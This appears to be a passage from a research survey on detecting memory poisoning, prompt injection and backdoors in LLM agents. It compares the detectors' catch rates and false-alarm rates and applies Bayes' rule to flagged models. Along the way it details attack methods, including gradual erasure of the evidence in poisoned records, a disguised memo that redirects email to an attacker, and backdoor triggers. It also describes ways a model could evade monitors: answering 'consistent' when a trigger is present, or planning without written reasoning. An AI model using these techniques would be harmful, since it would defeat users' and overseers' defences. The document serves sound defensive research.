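A prompt injection usually takes effect in the same session, so one monitor can observe both the injection and its effect. Memory injection plants false or malicious records in an agent's stored memory, where they can take effect in a later session. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that planting a record looks like a normal write, using it looks like a normal read, and no single session contains evidence of both.

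An inspector can check for poisoned memory when the agent writes a record, when it retrieves the record, and when it acts. At writing, the inspector can read the record's text and the query that produced it, and can block the record before it does any harm, but doesn't know which future query will retrieve it. At retrieval, the inspector also has the current query, the other records retrieved and, with access to a running model, the activations they produce. When the agent acts, the inspector can examine the action and the tool calls that led to it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that most work on defences focuses on retrieval.

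### Judging records as the agent writes them

The simplest inspection is to ask a language model whether a record looks malicious. Dong and colleagues tested this on their own attack, using GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as the judge. Their targeted prompt described the attack on the medical agent and told the judge to flag any query suggesting that one patient's data were stored under another patient. Their general prompt asked it to flag anything that might carry a risk.

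| Agent and data | Attacks caught, targeted prompt | Attacks caught, general prompt | Harmless cases flagged, general prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical agent, MIMIC-III | 131 of 135 | 123 of 135 | 34 of 50 |
| Medical agent, eICU | 130 of 135 | 121 of 135 | 3 of 50 |
| Shopping agent | 0 of 135 | 53 of 135 | 0 of 50 |
| Question-answering agent | 0 of 90 | 29 of 90 | 2 of 50 |

The targeted prompt worked only where the defender already knew the attack. The general prompt caught some attacks in every setting, but on the MIMIC-III hospital database it also flagged 68% of the harmless cases. In a memory of 1,000 records, ten of them malicious, a judge with the same detection and false-positive rates would flag about nine of the malicious records and 673 genuine ones.

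The attack is hard to detect partly because the attacker gradually removes the evidence. The attacker first asks an ordinary question about patient A and adds a statement that A's data are now saved under patient B. The agent repeats this claim as the first step of its reasoning, and the memory stores the question and the reasoning together. The attacker then repeats the process, shortening the addition each time until only the ordinary question is left. By then the agent retrieves the earlier records as worked examples and writes the false step without being prompted to. In the final record, the question is ordinary and the false statement appears only in the agent's own reasoning. It reads like a note about how the hospital files its data, and a judge without access to the database cannot tell that it is wrong.

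Some poisoned records contain nothing false. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "always prioritize urgent-looking emails", which is reasonable office advice but could lead an agent to prioritize a phishing message. The paper cites a benchmark in which detectors based on language models missed 66% of poisoned memory entries.

Faster checks compare embeddings, the vectors that a memory system uses to find similar records. Dong and colleagues found that the embeddings of their malicious records were thoroughly mixed with those of harmless ones, so a filter based on simple similarity would not separate them. *MEMSAD* (2026) describes an embedding detector that takes less than a millisecond per entry, compared with about 1.2 seconds for a GPT-4o-mini judge. The judge caught every poisoned entry in that test, but the entries contained blatant phrases such as "override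 all safety checks", and the paper warns that the judge could miss entries with innocuous wording.

Reading a memory's text cannot reveal poisoning if the agent has summarised a malicious document in its own words. *MemLineage* (2026) argues that such a summary is authentic and looks the same as a harmless one unless the memory also stores its source. Deshmukh and Das, in *MemShield*, likewise look for coordinated attacks in the records' metadata, which content-only detectors ignore.

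### Comparing the records an agent retrieves

A-MemGuard waits until a query has retrieved several records and checks whether they lead to similar reasoning:

1. For each retrieved record, the agent's model explains how the record bears on the query.
2. The system reduces each explanation to a chain of entities and relations.
3. It scores how far each chain departs from the others, and discards any record whose score exceeds a threshold.
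4. It saves the rejected chain as a "lesson". If the agent later proposes a plan that resembles a lesson, it has to reconsider.

Suppose an email agent retrieves four records while deciding how to handle an urgent request for a password. Three lead it to check the sender, but the fourth, which gives advice about urgent emails, leads it to reply at once. The reasoning based on the fourth record stands out, although the record itself looked harmless.

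Wei and colleagues tested A-MemGuard on a medical agent after an attacker had written poisoned records directly into its memory. With GPT-4o-mini and one retrieval system, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 2.1% at retrieval and from 100% to 36.2% on the final task. A language-model auditor that checked records one at a time reduced success at retrieval to 46.8% but left success on the final task at 100%. Against Dong and colleagues' attack on a question-answering agent, A-MemGuard reduced success from about 67% to between 23% and 26%, while the auditor reduced it to between 57% and 60%. Wei and colleagues describe the loss of performance on ordinary tasks as minimal, but in the same medical setting accuracy on clean tasks fell from 83.0% to 71.3%.

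The method relies on most of the retrieved records being genuine. In one medical test, retrieving eight records instead of two lowered the attack's final success rate from 42.1% to 4.3%, presumably because more genuine records were compared. But *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard fails when an attacker floods the memory with forged records that agree with one another, since they then become the consensus. Dong and colleagues' repeated queries also increase the number of malicious records that the agent retrieves together. When the agent retrieves only one record, there is nothing to compare it with, and the adapted version in *MemForm* (2026) skips the check.

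An outside test of A-MemGuard's published code was much less favourable. *MAFIA* (2026) reports that, on records from Dong and colleagues' attack, the code had detection rates of 59% to 78% and false alarm rates of 40% to 45% for six of the nine pairs of patients tested.

### Reading activations when the model receives poisoned text

The judges and A-MemGuard examine text, either the record itself or what the model writes about it. *RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) uses the model's activations instead. It studies systems that answer questions from a database of documents, which an attacker can poison in much the same way as an agent's memory. In the paper's example, planted texts make the model name Fuji as the world's highest mountain.

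RevPRAG detects poisoning from the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, taken from every layer before the model answers. A neural network learns to place activations from poisoned cases close together and far from those of clean cases. A new case gets the label of its nearest neighbour among 100 labelled examples. Across five models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights and three sets of questions, RevPRAG detected 97.0% to 99.9% of poisoned cases, with a false alarm rate of 0.1% to 7.0%. Detection stayed at 97% or above when only one of the five retrieved texts was poisoned. A classifier that read only the retrieved text caught nearly as many attacks on Llama 3 (95% to 98%) but raised more false alarms on all three sets of questions.

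These figures come from an easy comparison, because the data included only poisoned cases where the model gave the attacker's answer and clean cases where it gave the correct one. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognise wrong answers in general. Tan and colleagues also tested only single questions, whereas an agent may retrieve a poisoned record many steps before it does anything harmful.

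*Hidden in Memory* (2026) studies planted memories that take effect in later conversations. It trained probes on six open models to recognise inputs containing an attacker's payload. The probes' AUROC ranged from 83% to 99% and varied little with the payload's position in the text.

### MIND: comparing later behaviour with the first request

*MIND* (Liu, He et al., 2026) presents a detector for agents that retrieve memory at every turn. The paper reports that an agent's attention to the user's original request declines as a task goes on, and declines faster when the retrieved records are poisoned. The detector therefore judges each record by how the state it produces relates to that request.

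It starts by running the user's request through a frozen copy of Llama 3.1 8B and storing the activations at the last token, averaged over layers 9 to 12, as h₀. For each record j that the agent retrieves at turn t, it does the same with the task so far followed by that record, which gives hₜ⁽ʲ⁾. It joins the two vectors into one input of 8,192 numbers:

x = [h₀, hₜ⁽ʲ⁾]

Like MIND, Abdelnabi and colleagues' task drift detector compares activations from before and after the model processes external text. Their detector subtracts one activation vector from the other, while MIND keeps both vectors and learns which information to discard.

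It does so with an information bottleneck, which compresses x into a much shorter vector z, here of 64 numbers. The goal is

minimise I(Z; X) − α I(Z; Y)

where X, Z and Y stand for the input, the compressed vector and the label (genuine or poisoned). I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another, and α sets the balance. The first term penalises keeping details of the input, such as the subject of the conversation or text repeated at every turn. The second rewards keeping whatever helps to predict the label.

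Neither term is practical to calculate directly, so training uses substitutes. The encoder gives each number in z a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and pays a penalty of

½ (μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1)

A number with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every input adds no penalty, because it carries no information about the input. One with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 adds a penalty of 3.8, so the encoder learns to use it only if it helps to classify the record. Training replaces the second term with one that pulls the compressed vectors of genuine records towards a compressed version of the user's request and pushes those of poisoned records at least a set distance away from it.

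The classifier then draws several boundaries through this space. A record passes only if

z · wₖ < tₖ for every boundary k

where wₖ is the boundary's direction and tₖ its threshold. With two boundaries and thresholds of 1, a record scoring 0.4 and 0.7 would pass, and one scoring 0.2 and 1.6 would fail. Having several boundaries allows different kinds of poisoning to fail in different directions. The agent receives only the records that pass.

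Liu and colleagues trained MIND on one attack, AgentPoison. They tested it on AgentPoison with new triggers and on Dong and colleagues' attack, which was not used in training. They report how often the attacks succeeded but give no detection or false alarm rates for individual records. The table averages their results over four agent models. The first four rows are for AgentPoison on the StrategyQA question set, and the last two are for Dong and colleagues' attack on the MMLU question set.

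| Measure | No defence | Language-model auditor | A-MemGuard | MIND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrievals that returned poisoned records | 46.7% | 33.1% | 30.5% | 19.6% |
| Retrieved poison that influenced the agent | 72.8% | 40.5% | 61.2% | 33.9% |
| Wrong final answers | 55.9% | 42.1% | 31.6% | 31.3% |
| Seconds per task | 23.1 | 29.1 | 78.1 | 23.1 |
| Attempts that planted a record | 49.7% | 1.2% | 15.2% | 4.3% |
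| Seconds per task | 24.9 | 28.7 | 71.2 | 28.0 |

MIND let through fewer poisoned records than the auditor on StrategyQA, but the auditor was better at stopping new poisoned records from entering memory. MIND was 21% faster than the auditor on StrategyQA but only 2% faster on MMLU. Agents using MIND matched the average time of undefended agents on StrategyQA only because DeepSeek-V4 finished sooner with the defence than without it. The other three agents took about two to five seconds longer with it.

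Two results weaken the case for MIND. A simple filter that removes records with improbable wording left 31.8% of final answers wrong on StrategyQA, almost the same as MIND. Most of MIND's benefit also seems to come from using activations at all. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, a version without the bottleneck or the multiple boundaries cut poisoned retrievals from 44.5% to 30.4%, and adding both reduced them only to 26.2%.

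False alarms remain the largest unknown. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, an agent protected by MIND correctly answered a question about the United States Capitol from its own general knowledge, although the records it received were about hair, gender and a fried onion. Accuracy on such questions is therefore a poor test of whether the filter also discards useful records. Losing those records would matter far more to a coding agent that depends on its notes about a project.

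### Which methods inspect the model

None of these methods examines the model's weights, but they differ in how much else of the model they use:

| Method | Point of inspection | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o judge | Writing | Text only |
| MEMSAD | Writing | Text only, as embeddings |
| A-MemGuard | Retrieval | Reasoning that the agent's model writes about each record |
| RevPRAG | Retrieval | Activations of the model that answers |
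| MIND | Retrieval, and writing in the MMLU test | Activations of a separate model |

MIND uses Llama 3.1 8B regardless of which model runs the agent, so customers who rent a closed model can use it, as they can the Qwen3-8B probe in the previous section.

### Storing a record and acting on it

A poisoned record does no harm until the agent uses it. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) separately measured whether an agent stored a poisoned record and whether it acted on it. The agent could save facts, recall them, search a set of documents and send email. Its conversation history disappeared between sessions, but its memory and the documents remained. In the first session, the agent looked up the company's compliance rules and saved them. One document, disguised as a compliance memo, contained an instruction to forward all outgoing email to an outside "audit monitor", which was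 the attacker's address. Two harmless sessions followed, and in the fourth the user asked the agent to review stored policies and draft a status email.

Leong tried six defences on nine open models that all stored the instruction, with 40 attacked runs for each combination:

| Defence | Attack success, nine models | Attack success, seven models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6% | 99.6% |
| Two filters on the user's query | 88.9% each | 100% each |
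| A classifier and a small judge on retrieved documents | 88.9% each | 100% each |
| Security rules in the agent's instructions | 77.8% | 100% |
| Removal of the tool that recalls stored facts | 11.1% | 0% |

The last column leaves out two models whose results Leong could not reproduce. The query filters failed because the malicious text never passed through them. The classifier and the judge received it, but each flagged it in none of 360 runs. The fault lay with those two detectors, since Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged the malicious memo in all 50 presentations and raised no false alarms in 50 presentations of harmless documents. That test used only one memo and ten harmless documents, and it didn't run the three models as judges inside a working agent.

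Removing the recall tool denies the agent its genuine memories, and it isn't a form of inspection. Some models worked around the removal. Three others, from Mistral, Z.AI and OpenAI, searched the documents again, found the original instruction and followed it in 33% to 98% of runs.

Leong then tested 29 versions of commercial models. Seven sent the email to the attacker in at least nine of ten runs, and another eleven did so less often. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did in 40 runs each, although the attacker's address was in their memory in 40, 33 and 31 of those runs, respectively. But the user had asked only for a draft, and these models sent almost no email to anyone, so the runs did not show whether they would refuse the instruction. When the user supplied the content and asked them to send it, they included the attacker in 20, 5 and 6 of 20 runs. An agent with no record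 of harmful actions may therefore still have a poisoned memory that it will act on when given a suitable task.

The wording of the stored record was a better guide to whether the attack would succeed. In the follow-up runs with GPT-5.6-sol and Haiku 4.5, the attack succeeded in 11 of the 17 cases where memory held a plain instruction to forward email, and in none of the 23 where memory held a warning, a request to verify the rule first, or no mention of the address. Several other Claude models stored the address only as part of a security warning. An inspector who searched memory for suspicious addresses would flag these warnings too, and deleting them would remove useful protection.

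These results favour inspecting what the agent stores, even when its behaviour looks normal, which none of the six defences did. The attack depended heavily on the stored text. In an earlier version of the experiment, a bug replaced the attacker's rule with a bare label, and GPT-5.1 sent nothing to the attacker in ten runs. When the rule was intact, the attack succeeded in all ten.

Finding one poisoned record may not be enough to clean an agent's memory. Four of Leong's open models usually saved the malicious material under more than one name, so deleting a single entry could leave the attacker's address behind. An agent that acts on a poisoned record may also write new records about what it did. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory attacks, tracks this spread separately from the survival of the original record. The source document must also be removed, or the agent may read it again.

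When an agent acts on retrieved memory, an investigator can test whether a suspect record affected its response. *MemPoison* (2026) removes the record from the retrieved set, reruns the query and compares the responses. This gives direct evidence of influence, but the investigator must already know which record to remove.

A monitor can check the order of tool calls for signs of poisoned memory, even when no particular entry is suspected. The detector in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) uses only the log of calls and their times, without reading the memory or the model's activations. It works only if the agent fetches the attacker's address through a visible memory call, so it misses attacks where the agent gets the address from a document. Legitimate work can produce the same sequence, since an agent may look up a colleague's address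 and then send an email. Leong reports that flagging every memory read followed by an outgoing message gave false alarm rates between 25% and 58% across 13 models.

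## Detecting abnormal behaviour in single agents and groups

A customer who rents a model through an API (an interface that accepts prompts over the internet and returns the model's output) can inspect only the agent's actions, its messages to other agents and, if the provider shows it, its reasoning. Fixed rules for checking these records, such as flagging every message the agent sends after reading its memory, tend to raise many false alarms.

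More promising detectors compare an agent's behaviour with something else from the same task, such as its stated plan, the user's request, a second run without that request, or the messages of other agents. This reduces the need for a clean baseline.

### Comparing actions with thoughts and with the request

*Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents ReAgent, a defence against backdoors that makes two such comparisons. Suppose a user asks an agent to find every occurrence of "error" in a text file, and the ending ".txt" triggers a backdoor that deletes text files.

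1. At each step, ReAgent compares the agent's thought with its action. If the thought is about finding the file but the command deletes files, it flags the step.
2. When the task ends, it gives the model the whole series of thoughts and asks what the user's request must have been.
3. It compares this reconstructed request with the real one. If the thoughts included deleting files, so will the reconstruction, and ReAgent flags the run because the user never asked for that.

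The agent's own model makes both comparisons, with a few worked examples in the prompt. Li and colleagues also tried two numerical measures of similarity, but these separated clean and backdoored runs poorly, since the two requests may differ by a single word such as "Adidas". In one test, asking the model to explain its verdict cut the false alarm rate from 38% to 6% and the share of attacks it missed from 14% to 10%.

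The two checks are meant to leave the attacker without a good option. A backdoor that changes only the actions contradicts the thoughts, while one that changes both should show up in the reconstructed request. Li and colleagues trained both types into GPT-3.5-Turbo, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, with poisoned examples making up half of the training data. The ranges cover the three models:

| Task | Escaped, backdoor in thoughts and actions | Escaped, backdoor in actions only | False alarms |
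|---|---|---|---|
| File operations | 24–30% | 24–47% | 3–6% |
| Database operations | 4–10% | 2–33% | 5–10% |
| Online shopping | 12–37% | 10–48% | 12–24% |

The detector missed an average of 19% of attacks when the backdoor changed both thoughts and actions, and 27% when it changed only actions. SelfCheckGPT, an existing method that compares several answers to the same prompt, missed between 52% and 94%. The database results are the most convincing, because at least 88% of those attacks succeeded against every rival defence. For file operations, only 46% to 58% of the attacks that changed both thoughts and actions succeeded against a defence that rephrases the request. The comparison doesn't include an undefended agent, so some of those attacks may have failed even without a defence.

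Shopping produced the most false alarms. ReAgent might reconstruct a request for something "below $40.00" as "within my price range", which the model could treat as a different request. A more basic limitation, which Li and colleagues acknowledge, is that ReAgent struggles when the backdoored action fits the request, as when a user asks for sneakers and the backdoor always chooses Adidas. The backdoored translation agent that always sent text through one tool would probably pass both checks too, since its thoughts, its actions and the request would all be about translation.

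ReAgent reconstructs the request only after the task has ended, so if the agent both planned and carried out a deletion, the files are gone before this check runs. The check would still help the owner find the cause and stop using the model.

ReAgent also depends on a backdoored model being able to analyse its own behaviour. Li and colleagues consider this realistic because users would not choose a model without strong analytical abilities. But a model with those abilities might still not report the inconsistencies it finds. The prompt for the final comparison includes the user's request, and therefore any trigger in that request. An attacker could train the model to answer "consistent" whenever such a prompt contains the trigger, although the backdoors in the tests did not do this. A defender who has a separate, trusted model could use it to make the comparisons instead.

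Even with an honest judge, ReAgent depends on the agent's written thoughts reflecting how it chose its actions. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reported on tests that the UK AI Security Institute published in December 2026. Without written reasoning, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student competitor about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier model. A model that can plan without writing its plan down could attach a harmless thought to a harmful action. ReAgent would still catch an obvious contradiction between the two, but not a thought that plausibly explained the action.

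### Running a step again without the user's task

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, detect prompt injection without using the agent's thoughts. An agent's next action normally depends on what the user asked for. When an injected instruction takes over, the action depends mainly on the text that contains it:

P(next action | user's task, earlier actions, tool results) ≈ P(next action | tool results)

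The action should therefore stay much the same if the user's task disappears. MELON tests this at every step:

1. The agent chooses its next tool calls, but the system does not run them yet.
2. The same model receives all the tool results so far, with a neutral task in place of the user's. This task is to summarise the contents and follow any instructions in them.
3. The system adds any tool calls from this masked run to a list that it keeps for the whole task.
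4. It converts the calls into embeddings and compares each call in the normal run with every call on the list. If any two have a cosine above 0.8, it stops the agent.

The list is needed because the masked run has no other task, so it may carry out an injected instruction several steps before the normal run does. The comparison also ignores details that an attacker's call might vary. For emails it uses only the recipients, and for payments only the recipient and amount.

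Suppose a user asks a banking agent to pay a car rental bill of 98.70 saved as a text file. What MELON does depends on the wording of the bill:

| Contents of the bill | Call in the normal run | Call in the masked run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount and account number only | Pay the rental firm | None | The payment goes ahead |
| An injected order to pay the attacker | Pay the attacker | Pay the attacker | MELON correctly stops the agent |
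| A polite request to pay by bank transfer | Pay the rental firm | Pay the rental firm | False alarm |

The false alarm in the last row occurred in Zhu and colleagues' tests. They ran MELON on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and on 629 combinations of a user task and an attack. The attack success rates are averages over four ways of wording the injection:

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, MELON | Clean tasks completed, no defence | Clean tasks completed, MELON |
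|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.1% | 0.2% | 80.4% | 68.0% |
| o3-mini | 15.8% | 1.0% | 57.7% | 50.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.5% | 1.3% | 74.9% | 63.9% |

The most effective attack wording posed as an important message from the user, and MELON cut its success rate on GPT-4o from 51% to 1%. With MELON, however, GPT-4o failed 12 of the 78 clean tasks it had completed without a defence. MELON raised false alarms on nine of the 97 clean tasks (9.3%), which can explain at most nine of those 12 failures.

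Zhu and colleagues argue that all nine were real security risks, because the user had told the agent to follow outside instructions without checking them. This is reasonable when the user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list at some web address. It is less persuasive for the rental bill, since the user wanted the agent to pay the account printed on it. But a forged bill would look the same, and MELON cannot tell the two apart.

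Repeating the user's request after every tool result recovered much of the lost usefulness. With this addition, GPT-4o completed 76.3% of clean tasks, and the average attack success rate was 0.3%.

MELON's main advantage over a detector that only reads the tool results is that it ignores injections that fail. A detector that used GPT-4o to look for injections in the text raised no false alarms on clean tasks, but it stopped the agent even when the agent would have ignored the injected instruction. With this detector, agents under attack completed 21% of their users' tasks, compared with 59% with MELON and 69% with no defence.

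The masked run roughly doubles the cost of using the model, but it adds less delay because the two runs can happen at the same time.

Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that escaped detection. In 48 of them, the attacker's goal needed only a written answer, such as persuading the user to make an expensive purchase, so there was no tool call to compare. In another ten, the masked run called a tool to fetch information that the normal run already had. The remaining eight involved invented information or calls to tools that didn't exist. Comparing the agents' full responses, which might address the first problem, raised the success rate of the important-message attack from 1% to 17%, because the wording around a malicious call often differs between runs.

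An attacker who knows how MELON works might make the injected instruction depend on the user's task. For example, a line in a bill could name a different account for anyone asked to pay it. A model that is only summarising the bill might not act on that line. None of the four attack wordings tests this kind of attack.

MELON would also miss many backdoors, which it was not designed to catch. If the trigger is in the user's request, masking the request removes the trigger, and the masked run behaves normally. A trigger in a tool result stays in both runs, so MELON could catch the resulting action.

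Zhu and colleagues prove an error bound for a version that uses n different neutral tasks and averages their similarity scores. If the average for clean actions is expected to be μ, and the threshold θ is higher than μ, then

false alarm rate ≤ exp[−2n(θ − μ)²]

With μ = 0.3, θ = 0.5 and n = 100, the bound is about 0.03%. But it requires the masked runs to make independent errors, which is unlikely when the same model reads the same bill 100 times. Using n = 100 would also add 100 runs to every step.

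### Traces of an attack over a whole run

A monitor often has more than one chance to detect an attack. A trigger or an injected instruction stays in the context, so a monitor that missed it when it arrived may detect it or its effects several steps later.

*BackdoorAgent*, by Feng and colleagues, gives persistence figures for GPT-based agents of 43.6% for planning attacks, 78.0% for memory attacks and 60.3% for tool attacks. These figures are weaker evidence of this than they seem. The paper's detailed results list them as average attack success rates, so they measure how often the agent did what the attacker wanted, not how many steps a trigger survived.

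The averages also combine very different success rates. The planning figure comes from a single attack, BadChain, on two GPT models in question answering, coding and driving. The tool figure combines AdvAgent, which succeeded 88% of the time, with DemonAgent, which succeeded 33% of the time. The ranking of memory, tools and planning may therefore depend as much on which attacks were chosen as on where they enter the agent. The ranking also varies by model. On DeepSeek models, tool attacks succeeded slightly more often than memory attacks (42% against 39%), and on Claude models, planning attacks succeeded only 10% of the time.

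An agent under attack can keep doing its job. AgentPoison made a coding agent built on GPT-4o-mini carry out the attacker's operation in 98% of triggered runs, yet the agent still completed 57% of its tasks, compared with 59% without an attack. Someone who monitored only the completion rate would have had almost no reason to suspect an attack. A monitor therefore has to look at individual steps, such as an unrequested deletion from a database.

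A weak detector can still be useful if it has several chances to catch an attack. If a monitor has a 20% chance of detecting an attack at each step, and the attack affects five steps, the chance of detecting it at least once is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. This assumes that the errors are independent, but a monitor that misses a planted sentence once may well miss it every time. The chance of at least one false alarm also grows with the number of steps.

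Repeated checks are also of little use if the first harmful action is irreversible. In simulated driving, each wrong action changes the agent's next situation. BadChain succeeded 92% to 98% of the time against open models in simulated driving, compared with 12% to 22% in coding and question answering. Feng and colleagues attribute this gap to small errors compounding, but the attacker's goals also differed between tasks, so compounding may not explain all of it. A monitor for a driving agent would have more evidence as the errors grew, but little time to act on it.

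### Suspicious agents in a group

When several agents work together, one compromised agent can mislead the others. Suppose a reviewing agent in a software team reads a malicious comment and tells a coding agent to add an unsafe package. The coding agent's message announcing the change looks suspicious, but the problem began with the reviewer, so an inspector needs to know which agent sent each message and to whom.

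G-Safeguard, from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, represents this as a graph, with agents as nodes and messages as edges. After each round of conversation, it works as follows:

1. It converts each agent's outputs so far into a vector hᵢ, and the messages from agent j to agent i into a vector eⱼᵢ.
2. A graph neural network, which is a network that passes information along the edges of a graph, updates each agent's vector using the agents that send it messages.
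3. A classifier turns the updated vector into the probability that the agent is compromised.
4. The system removes all outgoing edges from the agents it flags, so that their messages reach nobody in the next round.

One update in step 2 has the form

hᵢ ← COMB(hᵢ, AGGR{ψ(hⱼ, eⱼᵢ)})

where ψ combines a sender's vector with its messages, AGGR pools the results from all senders, and COMB merges them with the agent's own vector. After two updates, an agent's vector also contains information about the agents that wrote to its senders.

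Wang and colleagues trained the network on conversations between groups of GPT-4o-mini agents, with the attackers labelled. They then tested it on five models and four arrangements of agents (chains, trees, stars and random graphs). They measured the share of agents that behaved maliciously or gave a wrong answer, which includes ordinary errors. In a chain of GPT-4o-mini agents answering common-sense questions, the share started at 29%. After three rounds, it was 46% without G-Safeguard and 27.5% with it, so the defence stopped the misinformation from spreading but did not correct the agents' ordinary errors.

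| Attack | Average reduction after three rounds |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection, common-sense questions | 21.4 percentage points |
| Prompt injection, MMLU questions | 22.0 points |
| Poisoned memory | 16.3 points |
| Malicious tool results | 12.7 points |

G-Safeguard was less reliable against malicious tool results than the average suggests. In six of the 20 combinations of model and arrangement, more agents misbehaved with it than without it. These six included all four arrangements of Claude 3.5 Haiku agents, where the share of agents that misbehaved rose by between 3 and 8 percentage points.

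The network worked well on larger groups. Wang and colleagues trained it on groups of eight agents, then applied it to groups of 20 to 80 without retraining. With 65 agents, 12% misbehaved after three rounds when G-Safeguard was used, compared with 51% without it. With 20 agents, the figures were zero and 26%.

G-Safeguard reportedly recognised attackers with an accuracy above 80% in groups where agents had different roles. Accuracy is hard to interpret here because most agents are usually not attackers. If one agent in eight is an attacker, a detector that never flags any agent is 87.5% accurate. The detection rate and false alarm rate would be more informative, especially since every false alarm silences a useful agent.

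Wang and colleagues point out that G-Safeguard cannot prevent the first compromise because it needs messages to analyse. Removing a compromised agent's outgoing edges stops it from misleading other agents but not from using its own tools, so a coding agent could still delete the other agents' files.

### Detection without labelled attacks

Another weakness is the need for labelled examples of attackers. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *BlindGuard* that real attacks are too rare and too well disguised to supply enough examples, and that a classifier trained on one kind of attack may not recognise another. Their detector learns only from normal conversations.

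BlindGuard describes each agent by three vectors: one for its own response, one for the responses of the agents connected to it, and the average for the whole group. A small network combines them into a single vector zᵢ. To train this network without real attacks, BlindGuard takes the response vectors x of some normal agents and adds noise in a random direction:

x̃ = x + α‖x‖ · ε/‖ε‖

Here ε is a random vector and α sets the strength of the noise relative to the length of x. Training pulls the combined vectors of normal agents together and pushes those of the altered agents away. In use, an agent's suspicion score is the negative of its average similarity to the N agents in the group:

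s(i) = −(1/N) Σⱼ cos(zᵢ, zⱼ)

BlindGuard then cuts the connections to and from the flagged agents. Miao and colleagues tested it with three types of attack and four group structures, and found that it generalised better than detectors trained on labelled attacks.

Random noise is a crude substitute for an attacker, who would try to write messages that resemble other agents' messages. Other detectors don't simulate attacks. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), which presents a later detector of this kind, describes two such approaches. One trains a network to compress and rebuild the graph, and flags the parts it rebuilds badly. The other measures how closely each node resembles its neighbours. Miao and colleagues doubt that general graph methods suit groups of agents, because many of these methods look for unusual connections, while a compromised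 agent may send deceptive messages through normal ones.

BlindGuard's score also depends on most of the group being honest. Suppose three honest agents in a group of four have similarities of 0.9 with one another and 0.1 with a compromised agent. Counting each agent's similarity of 1 with itself, the honest agents score −0.725 and the compromised one has the highest score, −0.325. If a second agent is compromised and its messages resemble the first one's, all four agents score −0.525 and BlindGuard cannot separate them. With three such compromised agents, the honest one has the highest score, and BlindGuard would cut it off.

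## What a flagged model and a clean result tell the defender

Detection and false alarm rates measure how often a detector flags models already known to be backdoored or clean. A defender instead needs to know how likely an unknown model is to be backdoored given the detector's result, which also depends on how common backdoors are.

### How often a flag is right

The detector that Zeng and colleagues built for rewritten neurons flagged 91.4% of the edited test checkpoints and 9.7% of the clean ones. About half of the test checkpoints were edited, so 32 of its 35 flags were correct. In a public repository, backdoored checkpoints are presumably much rarer. Suppose the repository holds 100,000 checkpoints and one in 1,000 has a backdoor of this kind:

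| | Backdoored | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 91 | 9,670 |
| Not flagged | 9 | 90,230 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 |

Only 91 of the 9,761 flags are correct, or about 1 in 107. The general formula is Bayes' rule:

P(backdoor | flag) = πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

where π is the share of checkpoints with a backdoor, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate.

The flag still raises the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 107. It multiplies any starting odds by d/f, which is about 9.4 here. The starting chance of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption, and a defender may have reasons to start higher. If an anonymous account uploaded an altered copy of a popular model, the defender might put the chance at 1 in 10 before running the detector. A flag would then raise it to 51%.

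If one checkpoint in 1,000 is backdoored, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.09% for half of the flags to be correct. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below even 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean checkpoints with no false alarms. Zeng and colleagues tested 31 clean checkpoints, so the false alarm rate could be anywhere from 2% to 26%, and the share of correct flags anywhere from about 1 in 23 to 1 in 280. Even this range assumes that the repository's clean models resemble those 31.

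The same arithmetic applies to monitors that score prompts or actions.

### Combining two tests

A second test can make a flag much more convincing. Zeng and colleagues also had GPT-6 Astra audit checkpoints, and it flagged 72.8% of the edited ones and 1.0% of the clean ones. The table applies both methods to the same imaginary repository:

| Rule for flagging | Backdoored, flagged | Clean, flagged | Flags that are right |
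|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 91 | 9,670 | 1 in 107 |
| Auditor alone | 73 | 970 | 1 in 14 |
| Both flag it, independent errors | 67 | 94 | 2 in 5 |
| Both flag it, shared false alarms | 67 | 970 | 1 in 16 |
| Either flags it, independent errors | 98 | about 10,500 | 1 in 109 |

Requiring both the detector and the auditor to flag a checkpoint removes most false alarms but misses a third of the backdoors. Accepting either flag catches nearly all the backdoors but leaves the defender with more than 10,000 clean checkpoints to investigate. If the detector ran first, the slower auditor would have to examine only the 9,761 flagged checkpoints.

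The third row assumes that, among clean checkpoints and among backdoored ones, a flag from the detector makes a flag from the auditor no more likely. This is doubtful when both methods look at the weights. A clean model with a few naturally extreme neurons could mislead both, and two of the detector's five features came from an AI system's own analysis of the attack. The fourth row shows the worst case, in which the detector has already flagged every clean checkpoint that the auditor flags, so its agreement adds nothing to the auditor's verdict.

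The auditor's false alarm rate is also uncertain, because it is estimated from one mistake in 103 clean checkpoints. Its 95% confidence interval reaches 5.3%. Even if the errors are independent, the share of double flags that are correct could be anywhere from 1 in 9 to more than 9 in 10.

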